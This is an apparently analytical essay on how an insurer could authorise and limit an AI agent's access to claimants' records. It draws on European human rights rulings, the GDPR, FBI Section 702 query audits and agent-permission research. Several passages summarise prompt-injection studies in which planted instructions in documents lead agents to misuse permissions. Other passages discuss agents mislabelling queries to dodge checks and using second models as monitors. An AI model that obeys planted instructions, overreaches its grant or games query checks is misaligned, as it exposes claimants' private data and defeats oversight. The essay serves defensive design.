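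Human checking of matches also protects only those on the agent's list. An investigator who reviews every clinic on the list has a good chance of clearing any that were wrongly included. But this review does nothing for the 4,000 claimants whose psychiatric notes the agent read during its search.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent combines selection and examination, which were separate steps at GCHQ. According to the UK government, an analyst had to record why examining the material was necessary and proportionate, and the system blocked access until that record existed (paragraph 294 of the UK judgment). When the insurer's agent runs a query, the rows go straight to the model. Any check on whether the agent should examine the material therefore has to happen before the model receives the rows.

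The agent also repeats the two stages, and what it reads in one invoice determines what it searches for next. This makes it harder to apply the court's rule that an authorisation must identify the categories of selectors. GCHQ's analysts chose selectors and had to justify each new one in writing, whereas an agent generates its search terms during the task. The insurer can still approve categories in advance, such as opening invoices for claimants with two bills on one day, but it cannot assume that the agent will stay within them.

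An agent may also act on what it finds. In the court's final stage, an intelligence service writes a report or shares material, and people decide what to do with it. If the insurer's agent can suspend payments or write to clinics, its conclusions can harm someone before any employee has seen them. It may also pass those conclusions to another automated system. Janjeva and colleagues recommend monitoring the cumulative intrusion of systems that feed into each other, because assessing each system separately can miss it.

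The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so it applies directly to a police force or tax authority that uses an agent, but not to a private insurer. An insurer in the EU must comply with laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers both companies and public bodies. The GDPR's definition of processing includes retrieving and consulting personal data by automated means. An insurer therefore cannot argue that data read only by a model falls outside the law, though it can still dispute how serious the intrusion was.

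The GDPR also has rules on automated decisions that significantly affect people, and these may apply even when an employee formally has the last word. *CJEU rules on what constitutes “automated decision-making” under the GDPR*, by the law firm RPC, reports that the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself a decision, because it ultimately determined whether a bank would grant a loan. By the same reasoning, if the insurer's staff almost always refuse the claims that the agent flags, the flag could be the decision. Claimants would then be entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it.

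Most of the court's reasons for making concessions to intelligence services do not apply to the insurer. The court accepted that states need secrecy about bulk interception (paragraphs 322 and 349), which helps to explain why it did not require services to notify the people affected. It dropped the requirement of reasonable suspicion because the services search for unknown threats.

An insurer looking for duplicate bills knows what kind of wrongdoing it suspects. It can disclose that it uses an agent, which records the agent can reach, and for what purposes. It may need to keep a particular inquiry quiet so that a clinic does not destroy its invoices, but that need normally ends with the inquiry. A company that adopts the court's safeguards should therefore not assume that it may adopt these concessions too. One concession that does suit agents is waiving advance approval of each query, because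 an agent's queries, like a service's selectors, are too numerous and change too often for anyone to approve them individually.

### Does borrowing the standard legitimise broad access?

A company could connect an agent to all the data it holds, set up an approval form and a review panel, and announce that it meets a European human rights standard. Critics of the 2021 judgments feared that states would do something similar. In the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), Nora Ni Loideain, a law lecturer at the University of London, cites the view that the judgments represent the "permanent normalization of mass surveillance". She also objects that the court's earlier case law treated access to intercepted data as a separate interference, whereas the Grand Chamber described a single process that becomes more intrusive as it continues. A company that adopted the Grand Chamber's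 view could present connecting a data store as a minor first step that hardly needs justifying.

One reply is that the standard would restrict companies more than it would permit. OpenAI's in-house agent relies on pass-through permissions, and requiring an independent body to approve its purpose and scope would add a further restriction. The court also requires necessity to be assessed at every stage, including the outset, so the proper result may be a refusal.

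That is a good answer when the alternative is an agent with few checks, but a weaker one when the alternative is not connecting the agent at all. The court accepted bulk interception because of threats to national security, and an insurer that wants to recover duplicate payments has no comparable reason. The court's criteria also would not settle whether to connect the agent, since they leave open how much benefit justifies an intrusion.

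The German ruling helps fill this gap. The Federal Constitutional Court judged the two police laws by what they allowed, not by how restrained the police were in practice. It required either a serious danger or strict limits on data and methods. Under that approach, the insurer could not defend access to the whole archive by pointing out that its investigators ask only about invoices. It would have to justify the most intrusive search the agent's permissions allow, and duplicate billing is not serious enough to justify searching psychiatric notes. The insurer could instead give the agent access to the billing tables and invoices but not the notes.

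## Authorising a deployment and setting its permissions

If the insurer decides that its agent may read invoices but not psychiatric notes, it needs a written authorisation that an independent person can approve or refuse, and permissions that limit the agent to what that person approved. The enforcement point checks whether each request fits the permissions on file, but it cannot check whether they should have been granted.

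### Writing the authorisation

A company can seek independent approval at the point the court chose for bulk interception, when it defines the operation's object and scope. It states the purpose first, because everything else has to be necessary for that purpose. It then chooses the data stores, names the categories of query, sets an expiry date and sends the document to the approver. For a search for duplicate physiotherapy bills, the insurer might write:

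| Entry | What the fraud team asks for | What this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding physiotherapy sessions in the northern region that clinics billed twice last year | Other kinds of fraud, and any search for customers with costly illnesses |
| Data stores | The billing tables and physiotherapy invoices | Letters, medical notes and mailboxes |
| Categories of query | Grouping claims by claimant, date and treatment, then opening the invoices behind a suspicious pair | Searches by name or diagnosis, and semantic searches across all documents |
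| Use of results | A list of clinics for the fraud team | Sending records to outside services, or suspending payments |
| Expiry | 90 days after approval | Leaving the agent connected once the inquiry is over |

A deployment's purpose has to be narrow enough to rule out some searches. "Detecting fraud" would cover almost any search of the archive, much as Britain's vague certificates covered almost anything about terrorism.

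Query categories are harder to write because an agent explores the tables before it knows which queries it needs. The insurer can let the agent read table and column names freely and give it invented sample rows, so it can explore without exposing real claims.

The entry on results is there because permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. An agent with permission to read an invoice does not automatically have permission to send it to an outside translation service. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish the tools an agent can call from the actions it is allowed to take. The insurer's runtime may offer an email tool for other work, but that does not authorise the agent to email anyone about physiotherapy bills.

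If an agent's access has an expiry date, someone has to reconsider that access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An intruder later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.

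### Questions to ask before approving

The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, is a four-page list of questions that an approver can start from. It covers four stages: concept, model development, operation, and use of the results.

Perhaps the most useful question is why an AI approach suits the purpose better than other automation, such as a fixed set of rules. The insurer can use an ordinary script to group claims by claimant, date and treatment, and the script will produce the same list every time. It needs a model only for the next step, reading invoices to tell a duplicate bill from two genuine sessions. If the script runs first, the agent may need access only to the invoices for the suspicious pairs of claims.

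Other questions about the concept are what effects false positives and false negatives would have, and who may change the model's settings. The insurer has to weigh false positives, which lead to inquiries into honest clinics, against false negatives, which leave duplicate payments unrecovered.

For the operating stage, the panel asks whether people can realistically inspect results as fast as the system produces them, and whether staff can stop the work partway to avoid producing unneeded results. For the last stage, it asks who and what will have access to the results, whether another model will receive them as input without human intervention, and how people will report harm. The approver should also ask whether the data are as limited and as non-sensitive as the purpose allows, counting anything the model could infer.

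The panel had data-driven models in mind, so its questions about training and test data are harder to answer for an agent built on a bought-in language model, and the insurer would have to ask the vendor. The Aid has no pass mark. The panel states that there are no correct or incorrect answers and that the Aid is not the legal test of proportionality under Britain's surveillance law. The approver still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the intrusion, and should record the reasons.

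### Who can approve it

The approver has to be independent of the team that wants the agent. That means someone who can refuse, whose pay does not depend on the team's results, and whom the team's manager cannot overrule. The Assessment Aid does not name such a person, so the candidates below are suggestions.

The insurer would do better to have a small committee approve the agent, with advice from the data protection officer, than to leave the decision to the officer alone. The officer has some independence, because the GDPR bars an employer from telling the officer how to do the job or dismissing the officer for doing it. But the role is to advise and monitor, and an officer who approved the agent would later have to check their own decision. The court found the same weakness in Sweden's inspectorate. The committee's chair should come from outside the claims and fraud departments, and at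 least one member should come from outside the company, such as a patients' representative. The outside member is the main protection against misuse by the organisation itself, because everyone else works for the management that might want it.

In a British hospital, the Caldicott Guardian could approve an agent that searches medical records. The guardian is a senior person responsible for keeping patients' information confidential. If the request comes from the guardian's own department, an ethics committee or another hospital's guardian could decide instead.

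A police force or tax authority should have its deployment authorised by an outside body, because the court required the body that authorises bulk interception to be independent of the executive. A judge or an independent commissioner could do this. In the UK, Judicial Commissioners already review surveillance warrants, but Parliament would probably have to extend their powers before they could rule on a tax authority's agent. The Technology Advisory Panel advises the commissioners, but IPCO (2025) stresses that the panel is not a decision-making body, so a favourable answer to its questions does not replace approval.

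### A standing service account

After approval, the insurer has to turn the document into permissions. The simplest way is to create an account for the agent, as companies do for other software. An administrator sets its permissions once and stores its key with the runtime. When an investigator asks a question, the runtime sends the query under the agent's account, and the enforcement point checks what the agent may read without checking who asked.

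This takes little work, and it suits an agent that does one narrow job for people who are all allowed to see the same records. But if several teams share the agent, its account needs every permission that any of them needs. At the insurer, the account would soon have access to the records of all 2,000,000 claimants.

When an agent uses one shared account for every employee, someone allowed to see only billing data can get medical notes by asking the agent, a flaw known as the confused-deputy problem. The database's log then records the agent, not the employee. Anyone who steals the account's key can use it until somebody replaces it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn about keys that organisations never change, share between agents or protect poorly.

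### Pass-through permissions

With pass-through permissions, which OpenAI's in-house agent uses, the agent accesses data with the credential of the person who asked instead of its own account. An employee cannot use it to read a record that they could not open themselves, and the company does not have to write new permissions.

But the agent also inherits rights that the person rarely or never used. Companies usually assign permissions by role, so an analyst may get access to every claim because nobody can predict which ones the analyst will need. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that companies accepted this compromise because setting a person's access separately for each task was not feasible. Rights also tend to pile up as people change teams, since employees complain about missing access but not about having too much.

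Human analysts didn't have time to use most of those rights. An analyst who opened a new claimant's file every five minutes, eight hours a day, would get through about 21,000 in a working year of 220 days, or 1% of the archive. With the same permission, the agent can cover the whole archive in one grouping query.

If an invoice contains a planted instruction, the agent can act on it using every permission the analyst has, including those the analyst seldom or never uses. An intruder who takes over the analyst's account gets the same access, and so does an analyst who wants to look up a former partner. A company that chooses pass-through permissions should first remove the rights that its staff do not use, although rights that they need twice a year will have to stay.

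### Task-scoped grants

A task-scoped grant gives the agent only the data, operations and time that one stated task needs. At the insurer it could work like this:

1. An investigator opens a case and selects the approved purpose, duplicate physiotherapy billing in the northern region.
2. A credential service outside the model looks up the authorisation and issues a token. The token allows the agent to read last year's physiotherapy claims and invoices from that region, and it expires after eight hours.
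3. The runtime attaches the token to every query in the case.
4. The enforcement point compares each query with the token's limits and refuses anything outside them.
5. When the token expires or the investigator closes the case, the agent loses access.

The analyst's role gives access to the records of 2,000,000 claimants, but the grant covers only 40,000, or 2% of them. An intruder who stole the token could read those 40,000 claimants' records at most, and only until the eight hours ran out. If the insurer first used a script to find the suspicious pairs, the grant could be smaller still.

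The enforcement point has to check every request, not just the first. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

The main difficulty is working out which permissions each task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for software developers. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no other access. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its context may now contain text that an attacker wrote. Clearing the context before choosing new permissions is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

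Noyan tested whether a second model could choose the permissions from a description of the task. The 600 task descriptions came from an invented company with six departments, and each description was labelled with the permissions the task needed from a list of 15. Noyan trained a small model on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100, giving riskier permissions more weight. Compared with granting all 15 permissions, limiting each department to those for its role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding the model's choice for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

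In making this gain, the model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, did so in 11% of tasks but granted more permissions that the task did not need. Noyan had decided in advance that a deployable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met that standard at any setting. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the model's performance, since it counts permissions that the model should not have removed.

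Noyan's list treated reading a database as a single permission, so the results don't measure how well a model would pick out 40,000 claimants from 2,000,000. A model that sets permissions from task descriptions will also grant too much access if an attacker has tampered with the description. The insurer's fraud inquiries recur, so a person can write the permissions once and the approver can check them. Automatic selection makes more sense for an agent whose tasks vary from hour to hour.

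A grant can also be too narrow for its purpose. The insurer's search would miss a clinic that billed the same session once in the northern region and once in the neighbouring one. If investigators keep running into such limits, the insurer should submit a revised authorisation to the approver. Otherwise, exceptions may accumulate until the grant resembles the analyst's role.

### Mandatory rules on rows, columns and attributes

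Mandatory rules are limits that neither the user nor the agent can change. An administrator labels rows, columns or documents, and the enforcement point applies the rules based on those labels, regardless of the credential used in a request. The insurer could hide the diagnosis column from all agents, limit each investigator's agent to rows from that investigator's region, and deny psychiatric notes to any task whose purpose is billing. The rule on psychiatric notes is an example of purpose-based access control. Lahjouji and Colaco explain that this type of system checks the purpose of a request against the purpose for which the organisation collected the data.

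Labelling documents takes much more work than labelling tables, where one rule on a column covers 2,000,000 claimants. Files usually have no access rules for their contents, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it. A letter in the insurer's archive may dispute a physiotherapy bill and also mention the writer's depression. If the person or program that labels the letter misses the mention of depression, the rule on psychiatric notes will not protect that information.

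*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system of mandatory rules. SEAgent labels tools by properties such as whether they read or write, how sensitive their effects are, and whether their output comes from an unchecked source. Its rules deny risky sequences, such as a sensitive write that follows from unchecked outside text. In tests with planted instructions and related attacks, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed tasks about as often as without protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps tools apart from one another, lowered task success by up to 34%.

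Ji and colleagues wrote their rules for the kinds of attack that they then tested, so the zero result may not hold for other kinds. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, whereas a medical archive should refuse such actions by default. It also lets a user turn a warning into a permanent exception, and a busy investigator might do that often. The researchers assumed that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker prompts it, so their results do not cover an agent that does so unprompted.

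Crude rules can do more harm than good. Noyan also tried forbidding risky combinations of permissions, but the bans had no measurable benefit when added to the small model's choices. Without the model, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

The insurer can combine these designs by allowing a request only if the investigator's permissions, the task's grant and the mandatory rules all permit it. The investigator's role covers 2,000,000 claimants, the grant cuts this to 40,000, and the rules hide those claimants' diagnoses. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a proposal for task-scoped authorisation, gives a reason for keeping grants and rules separate. In its example, a rule caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction. The cap holds for every task, but it cannot ensure that the agent buys what the user asked for.

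### Credentials that name both the person and the agent

The enforcement point can apply all three limits only if each request identifies both the person and the agent behind it. A service account identifies only the agent. If the runtime reuses the investigator's token, which is called impersonation, the database receives only the investigator's identity. Delegation puts both identities in one token, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends it because it leaves an auditable link between them.

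OAuth supports delegation through token exchange. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the process, which would run as follows at the insurer:

1. The investigator logs in and receives a token.
2. The agent's runtime sends that token to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, together with the agent's own credential.
3. The server issues a new token that names the investigator as the subject and the agent as the actor, in separate fields.
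4. The database checks the new token and can see who asked and which agent acted.

The server can also narrow the permissions during the exchange by issuing a token for the approved task instead of copying everything the investigator may do. OAuth expresses such limits as scopes, which are short labels such as "files:read". A scope limits what an application may do for a user, but, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes, it does not define the user's own rights. Scopes are also usually coarse. A label for reading files cannot by itself restrict the agent to one region's physiotherapy invoices, so the insurer needs finer rules at the enforcement point.

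The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) currently requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it, and forbids it to pass on any others. The insurer's document archive would therefore reject a token issued for its billing database. But the protocol makes authorisation optional, so the insurer has to check that each server it connects uses it.

The protocol's method for adding permissions also needs care, because it lets them accumulate. When a request exceeds the agent's scopes, the server lists the missing ones, and the software that connects the agent to the server requests a new token covering both the old scopes and the new. This saves repeated requests, but an agent that needed physiotherapy invoices in the morning and dental records in the afternoon could end the day with access to both. The insurer can prevent this by starting each case with a new token and having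 its authorisation server refuse any scope that the case's authorisation does not cover. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that an extension to the protocol now lets organisations manage authorisation for all their servers in one place.

Official guidance on agents' identities is still being developed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) received more than 600 formal responses to its February 2026 concept paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) completed general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agents' identity and authorisation.

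The six cyber agencies, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, give more specific guidance. They recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a register of trusted agents and denying access to any agent not on it. They also advise against letting agents change their own permissions, and against letting them delegate work without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

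### Why the enforcement point must sit outside the model

Christodorescu and colleagues explain why telling a model what it may read, and trusting it to comply, is a weak form of access control. A model that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still allows 1%, and an attacker can search for wording that gets through. A conventional access check gives the same answer to the same request, however persuasive the text in the model's context is.

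Models have done far worse than 99% under attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on material containing planted instructions to misuse their permissions. On average, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time against agents that decided one step at a time and 79% against agents that planned first. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, apparently because they were better at following complex instructions. Models newer than the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash it tested may resist better, but an insurer would have to repeat the test on every new model before relying on that.

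Training can make an agent less likely to overreach without reducing its task success. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to avoid using authority that a task did not require. On 500 new tasks, such errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of tasks that the model completed safely rose from 64% to 98%. However, Tu and Tu conclude that training does not replace permission checks.

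The credential should also stay out of the model's context, because a planted instruction could make the agent send a reusable key to an attacker. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out approved requests for the agent.

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured how much protection an outside check adds once an instruction has misled the model. The experiment tested five small models in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After a model read the planted instruction, Hagverdiyev recorded its next request and submitted that same request under a broad token and under three task-scoped arrangements, so differences in the results could not come from the model changing its request. Under the broad token, 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. Under each scoped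 arrangement, none did, although the models had made 2,054 requests outside their task.

The scoped arrangements refused no request that the task allowed. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, but the main experiment did not measure whether they finished the task correctly. A smaller test measured this on six tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. With planted instructions present, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs under broad permissions and in none of 24 under scoped permissions. The agents completed the user's task in five runs under broad permissions and six under scoped permissions. These counts are too small to rule out that scoped permissions reduce task success.

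Hagverdiyev also set the correct permissions for each scenario by hand, so the zero shows that the check works when the grant is right. The result does not cover harmful requests that fall within the grant. If a hidden instruction in a northern physiotherapy invoice led the insurer's agent to request the invoice of a particular neighbour among the 40,000, the enforcement point would allow the request.

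## Deciding which queries need a reason or an approval

A task-scoped grant that covers 40,000 claimants also allows a request for one neighbour's invoice, so the insurer can catch that request only by examining the query itself. It can require a written reason for some queries and someone else's approval for others. Both checks depend on the software recognising each query. If it doesn't count a search as a query, the search goes ahead without a reason or approval and leaves no record for a reviewer.

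### What counts as a query

SQL filters, semantic searches and file openings are easy to recognise, but an agent can also select people's records after the first results come back. Suppose the insurer's agent retrieves the physiotherapy claims of all 40,000 claimants with one approved query, saves them in a temporary file, and then writes a script to pick out one claimant. The enforcement point receives only the first query, because the script runs inside the runtime. A list of "related documents", a search box that completes names or a lookup in the agent's saved notes can have the same effect.

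The insurer should therefore count these later selections as queries, wherever the records are. It can put the temporary files behind the enforcement point too, or stop the agent from saving results that cover many people. No outside software can reliably determine which of 500 claims in a model's context the model is using, so the insurer should count all 500 as examined.

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) overlooked a search tool of this kind even after Congress had ordered the bureau to record and approve every search for an American.

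### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their communications with Americans, without a court order for each target. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), is the fullest official account of how the FBI searches this material.

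The FBI receives the communications of a small share of the targets, 3.67% in 2024. Its staff can search those communications for a particular American's name, phone number or email address. Officials call this a US-person query, and it closely resembles a person-linked query. Staff must design each query to retrieve foreign intelligence, base it on specific facts that make success reasonably likely, and avoid retrieving unnecessary information.

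From about 2016, Justice Department auditors found a growing number of FBI queries that broke these rules. Two features of the search software led to more errors. It included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so some staff searched that data without knowing it. A batch tool let staff run many names under a single justification, and one set of batches covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

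In June and August 2021, the FBI changed the default so that staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. Queries then fell steeply, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the programme, saw no other apparent explanation. From June 2021, an FBI lawyer also had to approve any batch of 100 or more queries, and in September 2023 this requirement was extended to every batch. Auditors found tens of thousands of improper batch queries from 2019 to 2021, and two that failed the legal standard after September 2023.

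From 2019, FBI staff could choose a justification for a US-person query from a menu. The court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, so in autumn 2021 the FBI began requiring free text before staff could see the results. Some users found ways to open the results without writing anything. Since September 2023, staff have had to write the reason before running the search. The share of audited queries that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year from April 2024.

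In April 2024 Congress began requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve each US-person query beforehand, unless the query could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. The FBI chose to let only lawyers approve them. Queries about politicians, journalists and their organisations also needed approval from the FBI's Deputy Director.

The published number of queries fell sharply over these years. In the table, the figures up to 2024 come from DOJ OIG and the 2025 figure from a US government fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026).

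| Twelve months to November | US-person queries by the FBI | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Menu of reasons already in place |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Opt-in searching, approval of large batches, then free-text reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Approval for searches on politicians, journalists and religious groups |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Reasons required before the search, and approval of all batches |
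| 2024 | 5,518 | A lawyer's approval for nearly every US-person query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No new approval rule |

The FBI originally reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* explains that the FBI used to count every search but now reports something closer to the number of Americans it searched for. The 2022 total was around 200,000 by the old method, so comparing it with the 57,094 reported for 2023 would exaggerate the fall. The 2021 total was also unusually high, because one investigation into cyberattacks on US infrastructure accounts for most of that year's increase.

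### The filter that went uncounted

In August 2024 the Justice Department's auditors learned of an "advanced filter function" in the FBI's main search system. After choosing a foreign target's phone number or email address, a user could pick a name from a list of people in contact with the target and read that person's communications. The FBI had not treated picking a name as a query, so the system required no reason or approval and kept no record.

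The auditors told the court about the filter and, after assessing it for some months, concluded that using it counted as a query. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year in a form that records each use and prompts users with the standard questions.

According to DOJ OIG, the auditors thought most of these searches had probably met the legal standard, because each one narrowed a query the user had already run. But they had no records to confirm this. Narrowing is also a weak defence, since a good reason to read a foreign target's messages may not be a good reason to pick out one American who wrote to the target.

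The problem may have continued. *FISA Section 702* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites press reports about a classified court opinion from March 2026. According to those reports, the FBI had been using another filter without following the rules, and the National Security Agency and the CIA had similar tools. The Brennan Center wants Congress to require a warrant for such searches.

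### What the falling numbers show

CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* reported that supporters and critics of Section 702 disagreed about what the query figures meant. The government points to a 94% fall in US-person queries between 2022 and 2025 and a compliance rate of 98.9%. DOJ OIG reported a similar rate for the year from April 2024. Auditors reviewed 9,089 US-person queries, including repeats, and found 127 that broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard, mostly because of typing errors or because someone forgot to limit the search. Only 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis.

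Just Security replies that nobody knows the true totals for 2024 and 2025, or the true compliance rate, because the FBI did not record searches made with the filter. That objection is fair for the recent figures, which are best read as minimums. It casts much less doubt on the large fall after 2021, which came directly after the FBI changed the default.

Some of the fall may also reflect staff not running searches they should have run. Several witnesses told DOJ OIG that the FBI could be missing threats. They blamed paperwork, fear of discipline and "audit fatigue", meaning staff avoided queries because auditors would question them afterwards. DOJ OIG reported these accounts as anecdotal and did not investigate the causes. None of the staff it interviewed who ran queries said they were reluctant themselves, though some had heard colleagues say they were.

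Critics use the same complaint to argue for warrants. Just Security points out that an agent who asked a court for permission without good grounds would risk only a refusal. It adds that a few thousand queries a year would not overwhelm the courts, as the government had said 200,000 would.

Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that collection continues because the law allows an existing court authorisation to run its full term. The court had already renewed the programme, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, and its orders last until 17 March 2027. On 20 November, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the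 law before the new Congress. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms and have long sought a warrant requirement.

### Written reasons at GCHQ

GCHQ analysts had to justify each new selector in writing, using a menu choice and free text to explain why the search was necessary and proportionate (paragraph 381 of the UK judgment). The European Court of Human Rights objected to the lack of prior approval for strong selectors (paragraphs 382 and 383). If an analyst misjudged what was proportionate, the written reason would record the mistake but not prevent it.

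The FBI's results are consistent with the court's view. The failure rate was 3.1% when most staff only had to write a reason, and under 1% once a lawyer had to approve it. But the FBI also changed its training, batch rules and disciplinary procedures in these years, and DOJ OIG did not try to separate their effects.

### Three tiers for an agent

The insurer handles 5,000 queries a day, too many to ask a lawyer to approve each one. It can sort them into three tiers and apply the strictest checks to those that intrude most on a particular person.

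| Tier | Which queries | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Queries within the approved categories that single nobody out, such as grouping claims by date and treatment | Nothing beyond the case's authorisation and the enforcement point's usual check |
| Person-linked | Queries meant to retrieve records about an identifiable person, such as opening a claimant's invoice | A recorded reason and a separate check of that reason |
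| Protected | Queries on specially protected people or files, such as a journalist's sources or a lawyer's letters to a client | Approval from a senior person outside the team, or from a judge or similar independent body if a public authority wants journalistic material |

The enforcement point should assign the tier, because an agent that labels its own queries can avoid a check by choosing the wrong label. FBI staff label their queries by hand, and in 2021 auditors found more than 60,000 labelling errors. Over 90% of these treated an American as a foreigner, which removed the extra protections. Most of the errors were probably careless, but DOJ OIG also describes an employee who used the wrong label to see results without writing a justification.

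The enforcement point can look for names, policy numbers and addresses in a query. It should also count the people in the result before releasing any rows, since a search for a 43-year-old dentist in a particular village may return one person's claims without using a name. Uncertain cases belong in the higher tier, because an unnecessary check takes a few minutes.

Requiring a reason for only some queries can encourage broader searches. If an agent needs a reason to open one invoice but not to retrieve a whole region's claims, it can finish sooner by retrieving all the claims. Queries that need no reason should therefore return only totals or claim numbers, without names or treatment details. The insurer also needs to limit what many such queries reveal when combined.

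The protected tier requires a list of protected people, which is itself sensitive. At the insurer, the list might include reporters, claimants hiding from a violent partner, and people suing the company. The enforcement point needs only the list of people, not the reasons they are on it. It should give the agent the same "pending" reply for every query that awaits human approval, so that the delay doesn't reveal who is protected.

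### Who writes the reason

At the FBI, the person running the query writes the reason. The DOJ OIG thinks this probably reduced improper queries by making staff think through the legal standard first. An agent that writes its own reasons removes that benefit, because a language model can quickly produce a fluent justification for almost any query without anyone at the insurer having thought about it. A planted instruction can also include a justification along with the request.

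The insurer can instead have the investigator explain once, in their own words, why the case exists. For each person-linked query, ordinary software then copies from the database the fact that led to that claimant, such as the numbers of two matching bills. The agent may add an explanation, but the checker should treat it as an argument from the requester, not as evidence. If the software finds no supporting fact, the investigator has to write a reason for that claimant.

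### Whether a second model can check it

A colleague could provide the "separate and objective verification" that the European Court of Human Rights required for strong selectors. A second model could also do this, and unlike a colleague, it doesn't get tired or depend on the fraud team's manager for promotion. But it may share the agent's weaknesses, especially if both use the same underlying model, and text that misled the agent may mislead the checker too. It can also refuse too many requests, as Noyan's small model for choosing permissions did.

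The FBI has developed an automated check, the Query Assistant, which it planned to launch in August 2025. Before running a query, a user enters its purpose, design and justification. The tool compares these with past violations and rates the query's risk as low, medium or high. DOJ OIG completed its review too early to measure the tool's effect. Some witnesses feared that a high-risk rating would lead staff to abandon a proper search instead of correcting its justification. The developers were also exploring machine learning to help staff write justifications, which could make staff less likely to think them through.

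The insurer could let a second model refuse a request or pass it to a person, but not approve one that calls for judgement. This model should be different from the one the agent runs on, and should be given the recorded reason and the relevant billing fields, not the agent's context or the full invoice. Some reasons depend on simple facts, such as whether a claimant has two bills for the same treatment on the same day. A fixed rule in ordinary software can check these better than a model can, because the wording of an invoice can't influence the result.

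### When approvers stop reading closely

People who approve requests may start to do so by habit if almost every request is proper, because reading closely rarely changes the decision. DOJ OIG did not examine whether FBI lawyers do this, but it found that approvals could be thorough when requests were few and sensitive. Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director until January 2025, said that he read each request in detail, asked whether a less intrusive method would work, and refused several. This scrutiny caused delays, and some requests waited weeks or months.

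The FBI keeps no record of requests that the Deputy Director does not approve. DOJ OIG recommended keeping one and suggested a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without giving Americans more privacy. But without a record of refusals, a reviewer cannot tell whether an approver considers requests carefully or approves them all.

The insurer should record every refusal and the reason for it. A low refusal rate might mean that the requests have improved or that approvers are missing bad ones. To find out which, the insurer could occasionally add test requests that an approver ought to refuse, such as one for the invoice of a claimant with a single bill, and count how many the approver lets through.

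Penalties for approvers can help too, but they may cause excessive caution. Since July 2024, FBI staff have risked penalties for approving an improper query. That gives them a reason to read requests carefully, but also to refuse whenever they are unsure.

### The insurer's 5,000 queries

The shares and times below are assumptions that illustrate how much work the tiers could create. The fixed rule lets the agent open an invoice only if the claimant has two bills for the same treatment on the same day.

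| Type of query | Assumed share | Queries a day | Who or what checks it | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 4,000 | Enforcement point | None |
| Person-linked, meets the fixed rule | 18% | 900 | Fixed rule | None |
| Person-linked, does not meet the rule | 1.8% | 90 | Trained approver, 2 minutes each | 3 hours |
| Protected | 0.2% | 10 | Senior approver, 15 minutes each | 2.5 hours |

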